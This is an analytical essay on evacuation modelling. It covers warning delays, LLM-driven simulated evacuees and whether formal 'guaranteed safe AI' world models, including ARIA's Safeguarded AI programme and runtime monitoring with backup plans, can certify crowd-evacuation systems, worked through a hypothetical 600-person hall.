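Wildfires unfold over hours or days, and researchers can follow departures through phone data. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) studies the January 2025 Palisades and Eaton fires in the Los Angeles area. For each small square of the map, it subtracts the population during the fire from the usual population, treats the difference as departures, and adds up these differences over time. As written, the formulas count people again in each time period they remain away. If a whole neighbourhood left at once and stayed away, the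 curve would still climb steadily to 100% and look like a slow evacuation.

### From warning to action

The Protective Action Decision Model, which Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry revised in 2012, describes what people do during the delay. They notice a cue, such as smoke, a warning or other people's behaviour. They then have to work out whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether to act now. When they can't answer one of these questions, they look for more information, which prolongs the delay.

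This would explain why a bell works so badly, since it prompts people to ask the first question without giving them the information to answer any of them. The Newcastle announcements with directions gave people most of the answers at once. The model may also explain why people at the World Trade Center who saw smoke could take longer to leave, because smoke shows that the danger is real but not what to do about it. The model is a useful checklist for anyone writing a warning. It doesn't include how long each step takes, so a modeller still needs measurements to turn it into a distribution of start times.

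Lygizou and colleagues reduce these steps to one number, the level of certainty at which a simulated person decides to leave. They compared thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With higher thresholds, fewer people set off after the fire began, fewer escaped, and more were injured or died. The result is plausible, but it was almost inevitable because the simulated fire grows while people wait. The experiment can't show which threshold real people have.

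Group ties can lengthen the delay. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of being ready to leave within two minutes, independently of the others. A group of four that waits for its slowest member then has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of leaving within that time. This fits the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center, in which members of close work groups took the longest to start. A model that draws a separate delay for each person and lets each leave when ready won't reproduce this effect. In some of their simulations, Zhao and colleagues instead drew one shared delay for each family, which keeps families together but doesn't make them slower to start than people on their own.

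### An algorithm for helping strangers

El-Tawil and colleagues' simulation of the Station fire gave people ties to the companions they arrived with. Help between strangers needs a different mechanism. *Modelling social identification and helping in evacuation simulation* (von Sivers, Templeton and colleagues, 2016) bases one on the theory of shared social identity and accounts of the 2005 London bombings. Its algorithm runs before each step of an ordinary walking model and changes only people's destinations and speeds.

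1. When the emergency begins, the algorithm randomly selects 80% of people to share an identity with the others. The rest head straight for safety.
2. Badly injured people, who make up 10% of the passengers, stay where they are until someone reaches them.
3. Each uninjured person who shares the identity looks for the nearest injured person within 10 metres who has no helper, and walks over. If there is nobody to help, they leave.
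4. Once the two are within 60 cm of each other, they leave together at 0.6 m/s. The average speed of someone walking freely is 1.6 m/s. Nobody helps more than one person.

A simulated evacuation of a train with 192 passengers took 467 seconds when 19 of them were badly injured and 231 seconds when nobody was injured. Von Sivers and colleagues conclude that helping has a very significant effect on evacuation simulations. But these runs compare a train with casualties to one without, so they don't isolate the effect of helping. Without help, the casualties would never have got out. The escape route was also too narrow for overtaking, so fast walkers were stuck behind slow pairs of helpers and casualties. In a wider tunnel the difference would probably be smaller.

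The simulated passengers left in pairs and in orderly queues, as survivors had described, and von Sivers and colleagues call this a qualitative validation. The validation is weak because the algorithm creates the pairs directly, and people in a corridor one person wide have little choice but to queue. Von Sivers and colleagues did not yet have suitable data for comparing the simulated times with real ones.

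In a second simulation, 60 people escaped from a single carriage onto a platform. Von Sivers and colleagues varied three uncertain inputs, first together and then one at a time, to see how much each affected when the last person got out.

| Input varied | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a shared identity | 21.62 s | 1.11 s |
| Share of people injured | 20.60 s | 5.43 s |
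| Speed of a helper with an injured person | 21.81 s | 3.29 s |
| All three | 21.35 s | 5.68 s |

They call the small effect of shared identity good news because nobody can measure shared identity well. However, they varied it only between 60% and 100%, which almost guarantees a small effect. When they varied all three inputs, they allowed at most 30% of the passengers to be injured. Even then, with 60% of the uninjured sharing the identity, the carriage would have 18 casualties and about 25 potential helpers. If only 20% of the uninjured shared it, there would be about 8 helpers, and 10 casualties would never leave.

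The London evidence doesn't rule out low rates of helping. Von Sivers and colleagues report that in one set of first-hand accounts, 42 of 127 people described seeing help and 11 described selfish behaviour. People may leave out help that they saw, so these counts don't give a rate of helping, but they can't support a figure of 80% either. The algorithm also has no family ties, so a simulated woman will stop for an injured stranger even if her own child is missing. Von Sivers and colleagues leave family ties for later work.

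### What other models include

Most evacuation models include less social behaviour than this. *Agent-based models of social behaviour and communication in evacuations* (Templeton, Xi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 models in which each simulated person follows their own rules. It sorted their interactions into eight types of increasing complexity. The simplest was avoiding collisions, so a model can count as social even if its people interact in no other way. More complex types included following others, keeping a group together and passing on emotions. The most complex was being influenced by others according to the strength of one's ties to them.

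Only 17 of the 70 models simulated communication. In these, people picked up information from trails, from others within a certain distance, through social networks or from an outside source. The reviewers had searched specifically for models with social behaviour or communication, so the share among all evacuation models is probably lower.

Leaving communication out of a model is a serious gap for anyone testing an automated guide, because announcements then can't change what people in the model do. The source of an announcement also matters. Templeton and colleagues cite research in which residents of high-rise buildings were more willing to engage with evacuation guidance if they thought its source was acting in their interests.

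### Language models as evacuees

A language model can respond to an announcement in ordinary words without a separate rule for each message. The language model usually selects a simulated person's actions based on a written personality and a description of the surroundings, and a conventional simulator moves the person, as in Durupinar's simulation.

*LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) simulated 600 office workers, 100 for each of six personalities. The workers received up to five alerts at 30-second intervals. The first mentioned a slight possibility of fire on another floor, and the last reported thick smoke spreading rapidly. After each alert, the language model had to choose "Evacuate", "Continue" or "Panic". Most of the neurotic workers eventually panicked. All the conscientious and neutral ones evacuated,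 while 80% of the extraverted ones were still at their desks after the last alert.

The prompts largely explain this. They described neurotic workers as anxious, impulsive and emotionally unstable, and listed "Panic" as one of three possible answers. Calzolari and colleagues also set every other trait low, so the same workers were "irresponsible", "unkind" and "unintelligent". The settings made the language model's answers nearly deterministic, so 100 workers with one personality are closer to one answer repeated than to a sample of 100 people.

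"Panic" here also meant standing still and waiting for help, which is freezing rather than panic flight. So even if the result held for real people, it would not show that anxious people abandon others. When workers who were leaving met someone who had panicked, the neutral and agreeable ones always helped, while the conscientious ones always refused, presumably because the prompt described them as "unaltruistic" to reflect their low agreeableness. Calzolari and colleagues leave comparison with real evacuations to future work.

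Lygizou and colleagues had built a similar link into their equations, in which neuroticism amplifies fear. In their simulations, more neurotic crowds had more falls, trampling and deaths, and when they switched fear off, nobody was hurt. Calzolari and colleagues used adjectives instead of equations, but both teams assumed from the start that anxious people cope badly.

Durupinar found that the agents' emotional reactions were largely stable when the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers changed. But how strongly the agents responded to their assigned personality differed between the four language models tested. A finding that neurotic agents panic more may therefore partly reflect the language model used.

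### Escaping with and without a known exit

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, put eleven simulated pedestrians in a public plaza with an armed attacker. Two entrance gates closed once the attack began, while three other exits stayed open. The pedestrians saw only their surroundings, drawn as a grid of text characters, and a second language model rewrote their memories during the run. Over 64 runs with different mixes of personality, 462 of the 704 pedestrians escaped, 202 died, and the rest were still in the plaza when time ran out.

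Of the 514 pedestrians who learned of at least one usable exit, 460 (89.5%) escaped, compared with 2 of the 190 others (1.05%).

The gap greatly overstates the benefit of telling people where the exits are. The simulator let pedestrians walk only over ground they had already seen, so finding an exit was almost a precondition for using one. Pedestrians who died early also had less time to find one. It is fairer to compare pedestrians by how they learned about an exit. Those who saw a usable exit escaped in 91.2% of cases, and those who heard about one from somebody else in 52.2%. This difference may also partly reflect distance, since anyone who could see an exit was probably close to it.

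Of the 58 pedestrians whose only information about exits was that a gate had closed, none escaped. In another case, one pedestrian knew that a gate was shut but kept walking towards it to check whether it would open. An announcement that names a blocked exit without naming an open one may therefore be of little use. Ma and colleagues suggest using their framework to compare messages that only report a closure with messages that also identify a usable exit.

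Personality explained almost nothing about who escaped. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over guessing from the overall escape rate, a statistical model using only the mix of personalities scored 0.004, and one using information about exits and warnings scored 0.665. Anxious pedestrians did judge the situation dangerous about twice as often as calm ones when relying on a remembered threat (52.8% against 26.3%). But the simulator used an equation that made their fear rise faster and fade more slowly, and it passed the result to the language model. The prompt also described highly neurotic people as changing direction more often under threat, yet the rule-following pedestrians, whose neuroticism was average, combined urgency with indirect movement slightly more often than the anxious ones.

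Every pedestrian was already walking when the simulation began, and the language model chose to keep moving in 99.8% of decisions. The study therefore can't show whether language models reproduce the long delays seen in real buildings. Ma and colleagues say it is not yet established that their simulated decisions match human ones.

### Checks against real people

Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior*, pay more attention to delay. They base their simulated residents on the Protective Action Decision Model and give each one a level of risk perception, trust in alerts and sensitivity to threats. A resident may ignore a text message, go home for a pet or stop to help a neighbour. They call human behaviour in disasters "irrational", but fetching a pet is rational for someone who cares about it.

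Mendoza and colleagues validated their model with two simulated residents and one stationary fire. The cautious resident kept further from the fire than the risk-prone one, which shows that the language model followed its instructions but doesn't show that people behave this way. They note that no records exist of the step-by-step decisions real evacuees make, so they plan to compare the model's departure times and congestion with real patterns instead. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who combined a language model with the same decision theory and tested the result using surveys of residents after wildfires. That model predicted well whether people had evacuated, but it did not address when they left, which is what matters in the 600-person hall.

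Researchers can't easily fill this gap. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (2025), a study of emergency planning at a university, notes that field experiments on emergencies are practically and ethically impossible and that observations are scarce. Ordinary crowds are much easier to film, and Zhao and colleagues used their graduation footage to test three versions of a simulation.

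The first version was a conventional model in which people waited in their seats and then walked to the nearest exit. The measured area emptied too fast, falling to half its peak occupancy after 7.8 minutes, compared with 11.3 and 11.8 minutes in the two real crowds. In the second version, a language model chose where people went, and families could coordinate. This made the simulated direction of movement more accurate in 15 of 16 matched comparisons, but the number of people present over time less accurate in 15 of 16. The simulated people spread over more exits and left even more efficiently, whereas the real crowd had stayed to meet relatives and take photographs.

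The conventional model had partly matched the occupancy figures because two of its errors offset each other. It sent too many people to the same exits, and the resulting congestion made up for some of the lingering it left out. When the language model reduced the congestion, the missing delay became visible. Similar errors could cancel out in a fire model, which might then predict the right total time for one building and be badly wrong for another with wider doors.

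The third version let families gather before leaving, and it matched the occupancy figures better than the second in all 16 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues had added gathering after watching the same crowds they tested it on, so they plan a new test on the 2027 ceremony. Success there would still be little evidence that the model works for fires, but the test would be stricter than those the other simulations have had.

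### Do language models repeat the panic myth?

None of these studies directly tested whether a language model has picked up popular beliefs about panic from its training text. Durupinar comes closest by comparing several language models in the same simulated crowds, but without data from a human crowd, there is no way to tell which model is right.

The indirect evidence does not suggest that language models make simulated people panic by default. In Calzolari and colleagues' simulation, the neutral workers, whose prompt listed both ends of every trait, all evacuated and always helped. The language model in Zhao and colleagues' simulation made people too efficient. In both cases the more obvious risk is that simulated people are too sensible. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that training language models to follow instructions and avoid harm makes them simulate people this way. Panic appeared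 mainly when researchers prompted it with a list of adjectives or offered it as an option on a menu. The myth of mass panic may still have contributed to the link the language model made between "neurotic" and "Panic".

A simple, direct test would be to replace the word "Panic" on the menu with descriptions of actions, such as freezing, or running without waiting for a companion. If neurotic workers then stopped choosing these actions, the label probably produced the original result.

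Researchers should also compare simulated delays with real ones. In Calzolari and colleagues' study, most of the workers who evacuated left after the second or third alert, within about a minute of the first. If everyone in the 600-person hall started to leave a minute after the alarm, the hall would be empty two minutes before the smoke became deadly. If they took five minutes to start, as survivors from the higher floors of the north tower typically did, 480 of them would still be inside when the smoke became deadly.

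## What a wrong behavioural assumption does to a safety guarantee

A simulation that misjudges how long people delay before evacuating produces a bad forecast, and the next drill may expose the error. The same mistake is harder to catch in a safety proof, because every step follows correctly from the false assumption. An operator may then choose the more dangerous of two evacuation plans because it has a safety certificate.

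### What the proposal requires

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects. A model over-approximates if it allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps for some things that can't. Anything the verifier proves about all the allowed futures is then true of the real one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, who worked on the proposal, gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50, which can be accurate without being exact. The equivalent for a crowd might be the assumption that everyone starts to leave within five minutes of a warning, which is sound only if nobody ever takes longer.

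The model takes the current state of the world and an action by the system, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set can contain a single distribution if the designer knows the odds, as with a well-tested smoke detector, but it should contain every distribution that might be right if nobody knows them, as with a crowd's reaction to a new announcement. An ordinary simulator has only one distribution, so a proof based on it covers only one view of how people behave.

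Some parts of a model can be more rigorous than others. Dalrymple and colleagues grade approaches from level 0, with no explicit world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. They suggest that a designer might model sensors at level 5, but they accept that social phenomena can't be modelled that rigorously. A safety guarantee for an evacuation system could therefore include a strong proof that the loudspeakers work but only a weak one that people will get out.

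One answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a proof can account for the model's own unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each of *n* steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. This is a demanding standard for a crowd model, because even an error probability of 0.1% per second lowers the guaranteed probability of safety over six minutes to 0.999^360, or about 70%.

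They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This argument may hold for such systems, but it doesn't apply to an evacuation guide, which can kill people by predicting their behaviour badly. Their better argument is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down.

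### Critics on modelling people

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land. Dickson argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats would require precise models of human bodies and minds.

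That standard is too demanding for an evacuation. A well-supported upper limit on a crowd's delay would be enough to show that it will leave in time, without simulating a brain. Dickson also takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, but the proposal accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm as well.

It is hard to find a limit that is both true and low enough to be useful. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and another calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". Ammann partly agrees, describing the approach as less suited to problems that depend on individuals' actions in ways that the law of large numbers can't smooth out.

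Averaging over many people makes only some parts of an evacuation predictable. If 600 people decide independently, and each has an even chance of starting to leave within a minute, the share who have started by then will be between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. But averaging doesn't help when one person falls in a doorway and stops everyone behind, or when an ambiguous announcement misleads hundreds of people at once.

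Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof can't be used to check its own assumptions. Still, moving the problem somewhere easier to inspect has some value. A fire officer can dispute a model's assumption that people start moving after 10 seconds, but has much less to dispute in a general impression that a plan is safe.

### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme based on these ideas since 2024. ARIA originally hoped that demonstrating AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general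 AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

Ammann has since become director. The revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), redirects £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The thesis lists many possible later applications, including transport signalling, robots working around people and hospital triage, but not evacuation.

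Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start for safety guarantees, since verified software has held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. But that success is weak evidence that guarantees about crowds would hold, because a program's code determines what it can do, and engineers have nothing comparable for predicting what 600 people will do.

Ammann's thesis also notes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine these carefully. Faster provers will therefore not correct a mistaken assumption about panic, and may lead operators to rely on it sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists world models with formal guarantees among the topics that need research.

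### How much of a guarantee survives

There is a simple limit on how much damage a wrong model can do. Let *P* be the probabilities in the model and *Q* the real ones, both for the same policy, meaning the same rule for choosing what the system does. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event:

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all events *A*.

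Harm is one of those events, so its probability in the model and its real probability can't differ by more than *d*. If harm has probability at most *ε* in the model, its real probability is at most *ε* + *d*.

A proof that harm happens in at most 1 fire in 1,000 is therefore of little use if *d* might be 5%, because the real figure could then be as high as 5.1%. Once *d* is much larger than *ε*, tightening the proof hardly matters, and the effort should go into improving the model.

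A model can also be right nearly all the time and still be unsafe to rely on. Suppose a model is perfect except that it leaves out a kind of jam that traps people in 1% of fires. It will forecast 99 out of 100 fires correctly, but the real rate of harm will be at least ten times a limit of 1 in 1,000. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the field, Yu (2026) likewise warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

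But the bound is often far too pessimistic, because it is based on the event whose probability differs most between the model and reality. Suppose each of 600 people independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something the model rules out, such as going back for a coat. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. If the model is otherwise correct, *d* is also about 45%, although one person fetching a coat will rarely stop the others from getting out.

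A designer can get a smaller distance by comparing only the outcome that matters, such as whether the hall was empty in time. But then *d* is the error in the predicted probability of failure, and finding it requires records of real evacuations.

Those records also have to come from the same policy. A model that fits a hundred drills with a bell may be badly wrong about a spoken warning, since people respond to the two so differently. The problem gets worse when software searches thousands of plans for the safest one. It tends to pick plans whose dangers the model underestimates, and these are often plans nobody has tried.

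### Two warnings and two models

The 600-person hall shows how a wrong assumption can reverse a safety verdict. As before, the doors let 4 people a second through, the hall takes 150 seconds to empty once everyone is moving, and smoke makes it deadly 360 seconds after detection. The specification allows at most a 1% chance that anyone is still inside at that point. The system can give a plain warning at once, or alert the stewards and delay the public warning by 120 seconds.

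One designer expects panic and assumes that people start moving 10 seconds after any warning. In this designer's model, an immediate warning carries a 5% chance of a jam that triples the emptying time to 450 seconds. Delaying the warning removes that risk because it gives the stewards time to reach the doors.

Another designer expects delay. In this model nobody panics, and the crowd starts to move 45 seconds after a plain warning. The late warning is also vague, because the people who held it back feared causing alarm, and the crowd takes 120 seconds to act on it. All these numbers are invented.

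| | Panic model | Delay model |
|---|---|---|
| Warn at once | 160 s, or 460 s with 5% probability: fails | 195 s: passes |
| Hold the warning back for 120 s | 280 s: passes | 390 s: fails |

Under the panic model, the delayed warning passes with 80 seconds to spare and the immediate one fails. Under the delay model, the results are reversed. Both proofs are valid, but if the delay model is the true one, the delayed warning leaves 120 people in the hall when the smoke becomes deadly, in every fire. For that plan *d* is 1, so the guarantee gives no assurance of safety.

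A model that assumes people will panic is not automatically cautious. It is pessimistic in assuming that they will jam the exits, but it also assumes that fear will make them move almost immediately. This second assumption is very optimistic, and it makes waiting look safe. A cautious model would allow for both a slow start and a jammed exit.

The two mistakes also differ in how many people they leave inside on average. If the panic model is true and the operator warns people at once, a jam happens in 1 fire in 20 and leaves about 133 people inside at 360 seconds, which averages to about 7 per fire. If the panic model is false and the operator holds back the warning, 120 people are left inside every time. To minimise the average number left inside, an operator would have to be about 95% sure of the panic model before holding back the warning. This comparison counts only people caught by smoke.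 A jam can also crush people long before the smoke arrives, so the true threshold would be lower.

The verdicts depend on a few quantities that researchers could try to measure. The delayed plan fails if people take more than 90 seconds to start moving after the late warning. Passengers at the Newcastle station took about that long with the best announcements, and far longer with a bell. The immediate plan fails the specification only if there is more than a 1% chance of a jam that stretches the emptying time beyond 350 seconds. The evidence for long delays is much better than the evidence for such jams, which is a good reason to favour the early warning but doesn't prove that the chance of such a jam is below 1%.

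### How many quiet emergencies would be enough

Disaster researchers' finding that panic is rare can't supply that proof. As the count of field studies showed, if none of *n* independent, comparable cases involved panic, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases. If one of them involved panic, it would take about 4,740, and the bombing at the Tower of London may be such a case.

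Few of the field studies cover comparable fires, meaning those in crowded rooms with fast-spreading smoke and few exits. A country that had 20 such fires a year and investigated every one would need 150 years to collect enough cases, and by then the buildings and the warnings would have changed.

The upper limit also depends on the cases being independent. If the 3,000 cases came from 30 venues with 100 cases each, and cases at the same venue were slightly correlated (0.1), the usual rough correction would reduce them to the equivalent of 3,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 275 independent cases. That would raise the upper limit to about 1.1%.

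Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from driving. They write that if an autonomous car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference is fair but weak, because a car with a true failure rate of one per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three failures per million miles. They add that even this inference no longer holds if other drivers change their behaviour, for instance by driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A crowd's behaviour changes similarly after several false alarms.

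Engineers need fewer cases if they design the building so that people can usually get out even during a panic. The specification limits how often people are trapped, so panic counts only when it traps someone. If panic would trap people in only one case out of ten, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on trapping by panic requires panic to occur in no more than 1 in 100 cases. Showing that takes about 300 cases without panic instead of 3,000. The one-in-ten figure needs its own evidence, but engineers can get some of it from experiments with doors, which they can repeat as long as they can find volunteers.

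Delay is easier to study than panic flight because it doesn't need a disaster. Unannounced drills and false alarms show how long people take to start leaving, though the times might differ in a real fire. Researchers can't stage panic flight, so data on it will remain scarce.

### Proving a plan against several models

Since neither designer can prove the other wrong, the obvious remedy is to include both models in the set and require a plan to pass under each. Neither plan for the hall passes under both models. The worst-case chance of failure is 5% for the immediate warning and 100% for the delayed one. Testing against both models at least shows that the immediate warning is closer to acceptable, and it prevents anyone from certifying the delayed warning.

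It also directs attention to the doors. If they let through 5.2 people a second instead of 4, both warnings pass under both models, although with less than five seconds to spare in the worst cases. The disagreement about panic then no longer decides whether the hall can have a certificate, but the owner has to pay for 30% more exit capacity. (The calculation assumes that a jam would still only triple the emptying time.)

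A less demanding option is to weight the models. If the designer gives the panic model probability *w*, the immediate warning fails with probability 0.05*w*, which meets the 1% limit when *w* is at most 20%. The delayed warning fails with probability 1 − *w*, which meets the limit only when *w* is at least 99%. Between those values neither plan passes. The guarantee now depends on *w*, which no experiment directly measures. Two experts who put *w* at 15% and 25% would disagree about whether the immediate warning meets the limit.

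In practice the designer would need more than two models, and it isn't clear where to stop. If the set allows for delays like the six hours that some World Trade Center workers stayed at their desks in 1993, the designer can't guarantee that an announcement will empty the hall in six minutes. The designer has to exclude very long delays, give them a small probability, or send staff to fetch people and include the staff in the model. The commenter who called useful over-approximations risible went too far, since the hall with wider doors passes under two quite different models. But a set of models that is useful for a crowd will nearly always leave out something that people have done.

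*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes methods for learning the set from data. They retain every world model that is consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if they can certify that it is an improvement under all of them. These methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments. With little data, the set stays large and the system keeps the existing evacuation plan, which in many buildings relies on an alarm bell.

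### Modelling the response to each message

Both designers correctly model the crowd's delay as depending on the warning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a robot's world model has to include people's reactions, because people change what they do in response to the robot's path.

This approach requires data on every message. To show at 95% confidence that the crowd starts within 90 seconds in at least 99% of evacuations, researchers need about 300 trials with no failures. A system with 20 messages would need about 6,000 trials, whereas the Newcastle study had five evacuations. The *Roadmap* acknowledges that privacy and consent also limit how much behavioural data anyone can collect.

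A system that writes its own announcements makes this unmanageable, because it might never give the same announcement twice. Ammann, in his reply, considers natural language too open-ended for formal safety specifications. An evacuation guide could instead fill in the fire's location and the exit to use in a few tested templates. But it would then have no suitable announcement for a situation nobody foresaw, such as a fire and an armed attacker in the same building.

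People's responses also change as they learn how far to trust the system. Suppose each false alarm adds 10 seconds to the delay after a plain warning. The immediate plan works as long as people start within 210 seconds, so with an initial delay of 45 seconds it would fail after the seventeenth false alarm, even if the software hadn't changed. The model therefore has to keep track of the venue's history of false alarms, which regulars will have experienced but first-time visitors won't.

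### Stating when the guarantee applies

A designer can also limit the guarantee to stated conditions, for example that at most 600 people are present, every door is unlocked and the announcement is audible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something like this for autonomous cars, with a full specification for the situations the model covers and a smaller core specification for everything else. In the hall, the core specification might require only that no sign ever points to a locked door.

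Stating the conditions behind a guarantee makes the certificate more accurate but doesn't make the building safer. If harm has probability at most *ε* when the conditions hold, its overall probability is at most *ε* plus the probability that they don't. With *ε* at 1 in 1,000 and conditions that fail in 2% of fires, the overall limit is 2.1%. The conditions may also fail in the very fires that kill the most people, as they did at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, which was overcrowded and had locked doors.

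Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. A building's safety assessment could also mark an exit as uncertified if no crowd has ever used it. But if that exit is one of four equal doors, leaving it out raises the emptying time from 150 to 200 seconds, and people may need it in a real fire.

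Before the system gives a warning, sensors can detect how many people are in the hall and whether the doors are unlocked, but they can detect whether the crowd starts to move within 90 seconds only after the warning.

### Watching the crowd and changing plan

The remaining safeguard is monitoring. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a deployed system compare its observations with its world model's predictions and hand over to a trustworthy backup if the two diverge. Suppose the hall uses the delayed plan because its designer believed the panic model. The warning goes out at 120 seconds, and the model predicts that people will be moving by 130 seconds. If the cameras show them still in their seats then, the model is wrong, and the system can switch to a plain announcement with directions.

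If people take 45 seconds to start moving after that announcement, and the hall then takes another 150 seconds to empty, the announcement has to go out by the 165-second mark. That gives the system 35 seconds to detect the problem and act. If the earlier, vague message has confused people so much that they take 75 seconds to start moving, the system has only five seconds.

Ammann's reply describes an arrangement that makes such deadlines explicit. An advanced controller may run only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead. This suits machinery, but in the hall the 165-second deadline depends on an assumption about how quickly people will respond to the backup announcement. A designer who was wrong about the original warning may be wrong about that too.

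The system also cannot retract an announcement. An autonomous car can often pull over, but a crowd that has heard "please wait for further instructions" has already lost time, and a contradictory message may make it wait longer. If the monitor switches plans whenever people are a few seconds late, it will also sometimes interrupt an evacuation that was going well.

Monitoring is still useful when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks one of its conditions. This partly answers a commenter on Ammann's reply, who calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, monitoring can't rescue a plan if the failure shows up too late to correct, and fires are too rare for a system to learn much from its mistakes. Delgrange notes that current estimates of a world model's error tend to be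 conservative and often static, and that they rely on conditions that stop holding as the system's behaviour changes.

The most dependable backup would work whether or not people believed another message. For example, fans that remove smoke could keep the hall survivable for longer. If they added 60 seconds, the delayed plan would pass even under the delay model, emptying the hall 30 seconds before the smoke became deadly. The fans need money, power and maintenance, and the proof would have to include their failure rate, but engineers can test a fan thousands of times without endangering a crowd.
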